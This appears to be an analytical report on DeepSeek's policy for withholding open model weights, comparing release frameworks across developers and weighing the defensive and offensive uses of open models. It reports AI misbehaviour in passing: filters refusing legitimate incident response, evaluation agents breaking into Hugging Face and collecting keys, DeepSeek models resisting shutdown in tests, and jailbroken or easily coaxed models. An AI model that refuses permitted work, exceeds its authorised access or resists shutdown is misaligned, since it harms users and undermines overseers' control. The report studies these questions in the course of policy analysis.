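Meta has become less committed to open weights since then. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions. The framework may have contributed to this change, but competition and the cost of building models could explain it just as well.

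Amazon is more relevant to the current comparison because Raschka ranks its Ergo as the best American open-weight model. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, sets "critical capability thresholds" for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. A model that crosses one of these thresholds needs adequate safeguards before Amazon deploys it, however capable rival models are.

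Amazon hosted its main models when it wrote that rule, so a filter on its servers could count as a safeguard. For Ergo, only safeguards in the weights would help against someone who had downloaded them. An absolute threshold therefore does not replace DeepSeek's separate assessment of each channel.

### The rules side by side

The entries for Meta and Amazon describe their 2025 frameworks, and the entry for OpenAI describes the gpt-oss release.

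| Developer | What triggers extra review | Absolute or relative | Tests without guardrails | Who decides | What it publishes | Weights withheld under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Matching the best open-weight model in any of four areas | Relative tiers, then described red lines | Yes | Internal ethics committee | Model card with test summary and reasons | No known case |
| Alibaba | No stated trigger | Neither | Not stated | Not stated | General principles | Qwen4-Max is closed, but under no stated rule |
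| Tencent | No stated trigger | Neither | Not stated | Not stated | Safety report promised with the weights | No known case; Hy4 weights still pending in mid-November |
| Moonshot AI | Hacking ability near that of closed models | Relative | Exploit test with and without the data removal | Not stated | Scores in a launch post | No known case |
| Meta | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | Mostly absolute | Risk judged in the planned form of release | Senior decision-makers | Framework | No known case |
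| OpenAI | High capability, or a large advance on open models | Both | Yes, and after malicious fine-tuning | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | System card and research paper | No; two delays |
| Amazon | Crossing a critical capability threshold | Absolute | Tests of maximum capability | Senior leaders | Framework | No known case |

None of the seven developers has publicly refused to release weights because a model failed its release rule. That could mean the models have been safe enough so far, since most open-weight models have been well behind the frontier. It could also mean companies make these decisions quietly, or weaken a model until it passes, as Moonshot did. A published refusal would be much better evidence that a rule can stop a company from releasing a model it wants to release.

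The table also shows how far the Chinese companies' recent measures differ from DeepSeek's policy. Removing attack data changes one model, while a release rule determines what happens to the next model if the removal does not work. Moonshot has some of both. DeepSeek has the more complete rule but has not reported a test comparing results with and without its own filtering.

### Clauses about rivals' releases

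Some developers that mainly sell hosted models also let competitors' behaviour affect their safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

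Anthropic had a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another company passed a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic replaced much of that policy in February 2026. Under the new version, a commitment to delay development depends partly on whether the company considers itself ahead of its competitors.

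Like DeepSeek's tiers, these clauses are based on marginal risk and can let the least careful developer set the standard. But they differ from DeepSeek's rule in three practical ways.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses take effect only if the company decides to use them, and both companies promised to explain that decision publicly. Under DeepSeek's rule, a rival's release can lower a candidate model's tier automatically, and DeepSeek has no reported duty to announce the change or to check whether the world has become more dangerous.

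DeepSeek is stricter than OpenAI about which rival models count. A competitor's hosted model can lower a candidate only from L3 to L2, because DeepSeek waives the red-line analysis only when a downloadable model is stronger. Under OpenAI's wording, a badly protected hosted model might justify weaker safeguards, even though its developer could still repair it or switch it off.

A mistake would also be harder for DeepSeek to correct, because published weights cannot be recalled, whereas OpenAI could restore a relaxed filter the same day. A rule for open weights should therefore require more evidence about the rival's model before that model counts as a reason to release.

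DeepSeek could adopt OpenAI's first two conditions quite easily. Before treating a candidate as L1 because of a recent release, it could confirm with its own tests that the rival model has the dangerous skill and that people can use it in practice. It could then name the rival model in the model card so that outsiders could repeat the comparison.

Developers may also choose not to relax their precautions when their rules allow it. Guancha reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, although its competitors had made no matching promise. DeepSeek can likewise withhold a model that its rule would let it publish.

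## What withholding weights would gain and cost

Withholding a model's weights hurts users only if the models they can still download are not good enough for their needs, and it protects the public only if attackers would have done more harm with the new model than with the old ones.

### Which benefits need the strongest model

DeepSeek credits open weights with faster research, economic innovation, outside inspection, data that stays on the user's machines, defences that users can adapt, and less dependence on one provider. Liu Xiaojie adds that DeepSeek expects openness to strengthen society's overall defences. According to ChinaTechNews, the reasoning is that security staff can run a model locally and outside programmers can build new safety tools on it.

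Privacy and independence hardly depend on how strong the model is. A hospital that runs last year's model keeps its records in-house just as well as one that runs the newest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes a related benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Providers cannot change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and this is also true of old models. The hospital does give up quality by using an older model. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A programmer would notice the difference, but someone who summarises medical notes might not.

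For economic innovation, price matters as well as strength. AISI calculates that security tasks both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used the developers' advertised prices but ran V4 Pro through another provider, so the real costs may differ. When DeepSeek publishes weights, other companies can sell access to the same model, which limits what DeepSeek can charge. If it withheld the weights, it would not face that competition, and customers would keep the saving as long as DeepSeek kept its prices low.

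Researchers can develop many of their methods on older models, though some behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. But outsiders who want to know how a particular model behaves need access to that model. If DeepSeek hosted an L3 model and kept the weights, they could test it only through the filters, so they would know least about the model with the most dangerous skills. DeepSeek could reduce this problem by giving the weights to a few testing institutes under strict security.

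### How defenders have used open models

The best-documented defensive use followed a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an automated attacker that got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse.

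Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models. Their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the access keys in the logs left Hugging Face's systems.

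GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when AISI tested it, but it was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Under DeepSeek's rule it would probably have been rated L2 for cyberattacks, so a developer that withheld only L3 weights could still have published it. SANS, a security training organisation, concludes from the case that closed models are usually the best, but a local one sometimes makes more sense.

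Other evidence is weaker. Lawfare, a law and security site, reports that researchers are getting better at using open models to find software flaws, even when those models are less capable than the newest closed ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicised a case in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. That figure comes from one developer who used the model.

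A hosted service could let verified defenders past its filters. Webster recounts that Anthropic at first restricted its Mythos model to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their systems. DeepSeek could do the same, but foreign companies would then have to send logs containing live passwords to a Chinese provider during a break-in, and many would refuse.

### How attackers have used them

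Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used when it published its account. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, because OpenAI itself was running the model.

Criminals also used closed models heavily in late 2025 and early 2026. Lawfare describes one hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial models. Check Point Research, part of a security company, followed criminals' discussions in January and February 2026. It found that more criminals were trying to run their own models, but those models performed worse, and few criminals managed to fine-tune them. As of December 2025, Transformer had seen few concrete cases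 of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm.

Open models seem to have become more important to attackers since then. According to research by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, summarised by the security news site OODA Loop, hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began to use AI, mainly open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found that criminals had easy access to open-source AI in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint collected over 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime, though these indicate interest more than damage.

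Attackers who download a model may not need to alter it. AISI got V4 Pro to do tasks it had refused just by asking a few more times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, and the model refused none of them.

Criminals used closed models despite the filters and the risk of losing their accounts because the downloadable models were worse. If DeepSeek published a model as good as the best closed ones, criminals would no longer have that reason to stay with a service that can monitor them. The early evidence therefore does not show that open weights are harmless.

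The gap between open and closed models also gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a window in which they can use the strongest closed models to prepare before similar skills become available without safeguards. An L3 release would end that window immediately and permanently.

### A model that is L3 only in cyberattacks

Suppose, again with invented scores, that in spring 2027 DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 80 in cyberattacks. The best open-weight model scores 62 and the frontier is 78. The new model is L1 in the other three areas, but its cyber score alone is enough to require a safety margin before DeepSeek can publish the weights.

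Such a model would be far ahead of today's. One of AISI's exercises is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far in it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than the best closed models. Suppose the new model completes the whole attack, even against active defenders, which the exercise doesn't include. DeepSeek then finds no safety margin for the downloadable version but judges the hosted version acceptable, so it opens the service and withholds the weights.

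If publishing the weights led to 12 extra attacks a year and hosting the model led to 2, DeepSeek would prevent (12 − 2) × 0.5 = 5 attacks by holding the weights back for six months. If a rival published an equally capable model after two months, the delay would prevent fewer than 2.

The benefit would end with the delay if defenders did nothing, but it could last longer if they used the time to repair software. If they repaired enough in those six months to halve the number of attacks, publishing the weights afterwards would lead to 6 attacks a year instead of 12. The repairs would then prevent more attacks in the first year after release than the delay had.

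Security researchers could use the hosted model to look for flaws, but its filters might block legitimate work, as they did at Hugging Face. To fine-tune a model or study its internal workings, researchers would have to use the older model, which scored 62. Software makers would benefit because they could search their own products for flaws with the new model, while most attackers could use it only under supervision.

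**A foreign company that runs models locally** might lose a lot even if it only wants the model for, say, translating contracts, because DeepSeek withholds the whole model, not just its dangerous hacking skills. The company could keep using its present weights or switch to a rival's. It could also use DeepSeek's hosted service, unless it chose open weights to keep its data in-house.

DeepSeek could help such companies by publishing a version without the dangerous skill, one of the options ifeng Tech lists. But when Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model lost only a little of its hacking ability. DeepSeek would need to reduce the skill much further, and more durably, to turn an L3 model into one it could safely publish.

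Withholding weights would give rival laboratories a chance to attract disappointed DeepSeek users. Other Chinese developers are still releasing weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in October (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). A rival could also ask DeepSeek's hosted model many questions and train its own model on the answers. DeepSeek would have to detect and block this to keep its lead.

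If DeepSeek withheld the weights, an attacker with little money or skill would have to use an older model or trick the hosted one. DeepSeek could see suspicious requests and close the account, though Concordia AI's tests suggest that its filters stop only some attacks. Government-backed hackers have more options, such as stealing the weights. The Chinese groups that TeamT5 describes might get access to a model that DeepSeek kept from everyone else, because China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. There is no report that this has happened.

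Webster is unsure how many attackers a better open model would help, because they would need to have the skill, computing power and motive for an attack and lack only the model. This doubt is reasonable for expert groups, which can already do a lot. It applies less to ordinary criminals if the model can supply most of the skill, as in this example.

### Commercial reasons to publish or withhold

DeepSeek could earn more from a model that only it can offer. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely closed its strongest Qwen 3.6 model for business reasons. Chinese developers have tried several ways to make money from open weights, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found it uncertain whether these would work in the long run. DeepSeek has many users. According to headlines on Yicai's website in November, it topped the usage rankings for five weeks, but Chinese models still had to prove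 they could make money.

Openness has helped DeepSeek win those users. According to Webster, it brings Chinese start-ups attention, which helps them attract investors and staff. It also means they need fewer chips, which American export controls keep in short supply, because DeepSeek does not have to serve customers who download its models and run them elsewhere. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can host more of its customers itself, so DeepSeek has less reason than Alibaba to close its best models.

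Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have asked outside companies that host their open models for a share of the revenue. DeepSeek could do the same by releasing its weights under a different licence, and would then have less to gain financially from withholding them.

Competition also weakens the case for restraint. If DeepSeek expects a rival to publish an equivalent model within weeks, it would lose users by waiting and protect the public only briefly. But the rival can reason the same way about DeepSeek, and then neither waits. An agreement among the leading open-weight developers to hold back L3 models for a fixed period would deal with this better than one company's policy, provided all the important developers joined.

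Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek had withheld a model for safety or for money. SiliconANGLE reports that Sacks has already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. DeepSeek could face similar suspicion, since it does not plan to publish the full red-line analysis. If it kept the weights private even after stronger open models had moved the candidate down to L1, safety would no longer be a convincing explanation. Outsiders could check for this most easily if DeepSeek published its tiers.

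### Early reactions

Guancha reported on 4 December that many developers feared DeepSeek would stop publishing weights altogether. Guancha disagreed, citing the commitment to open weights at the start of the document, and saw the policy as DeepSeek setting a safety boundary rather than simply tightening its release rules.

Foreign headlines were also divided. *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, announced that DeepSeek will limit open releases, while a ChinaTechNews headline said that DeepSeek was not abandoning open-source AI. The Kommersant article, which draws on Bloomberg and Reuters, is more careful than its headline. It reports that new models will not necessarily be open, but that DeepSeek might not withhold any.

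In October, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that proposed export controls had raised fears that Beijing might cut off the models that foreign start-ups and research institutions depend on. DeepSeek itself gave users little reason to expect a sudden stop to its releases. On 2 December, the day before the policy appeared, a headline on Yicai's website credited an open-source release by DeepSeek with a surge in shares linked to Huawei's AI chips.

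The reports by Guancha, Liu, Zhao, Kommersant and ChinaTechNews quote no named outside expert on the policy, perhaps because the document was online for less than a day. Webster had anticipated such a policy in August, writing that companies might decide for themselves that some models were not safe to release openly.

### Why DeepSeek published the policy in December

DeepSeek has given no reason for the timing. Four explanations are plausible, and none has direct support.

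| Explanation | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Tests published in October and November found that two DeepSeek models resisted shutdown | Any statement that the results led to the policy |
| Chinese regulation | In October the government proposed export controls on leading AI models | Any report that officials asked DeepSeek for a policy |
| US–China talks | In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI | Any known link to DeepSeek |
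| Finance | In November a headline reported 31 investors in DeepSeek | Any sign that investors wanted a policy |

The safety findings probably did not prompt the policy by themselves. Concordia AI's report came out only a week before the policy, which left very little time to design tiers and set up a committee. DeepSeek had commissioned the report, so it more likely planned both as parts of the same safety work.

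The policy's content most closely matches China's draft export rules. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft does not restrict access through APIs and websites, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek makes much the same distinction at L3, where it can sell access to a model whose weights it may not publish. The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, 18 days before the policy appeared.

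It is unclear how the controls would apply to a new open-weight release. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports an exemption for technology already public through open source, but a new model's weights are not public until they are released. AsiaOne also mentions simpler licensing for open-source exports. A developer that expected to apply for such licences would have a good reason to write down how it assesses its models, though it is conjecture that DeepSeek thought this way.

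The link to the US–China talks is weaker. The new dialogue comes with a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a Chinese company with a public policy on loss of control would suit a government that wanted to look responsible. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and better protection against loss of control. DeepSeek's policy fits both aims, but the company could have taken its concern with loss of control from Concordia AI's framework.

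The financial explanation is almost entirely conjecture. New investors might want DeepSeek to earn more from its best models, or to lower the risk that one of them causes a disaster, but those investors might equally want the company to continue the open releases that made it famous.
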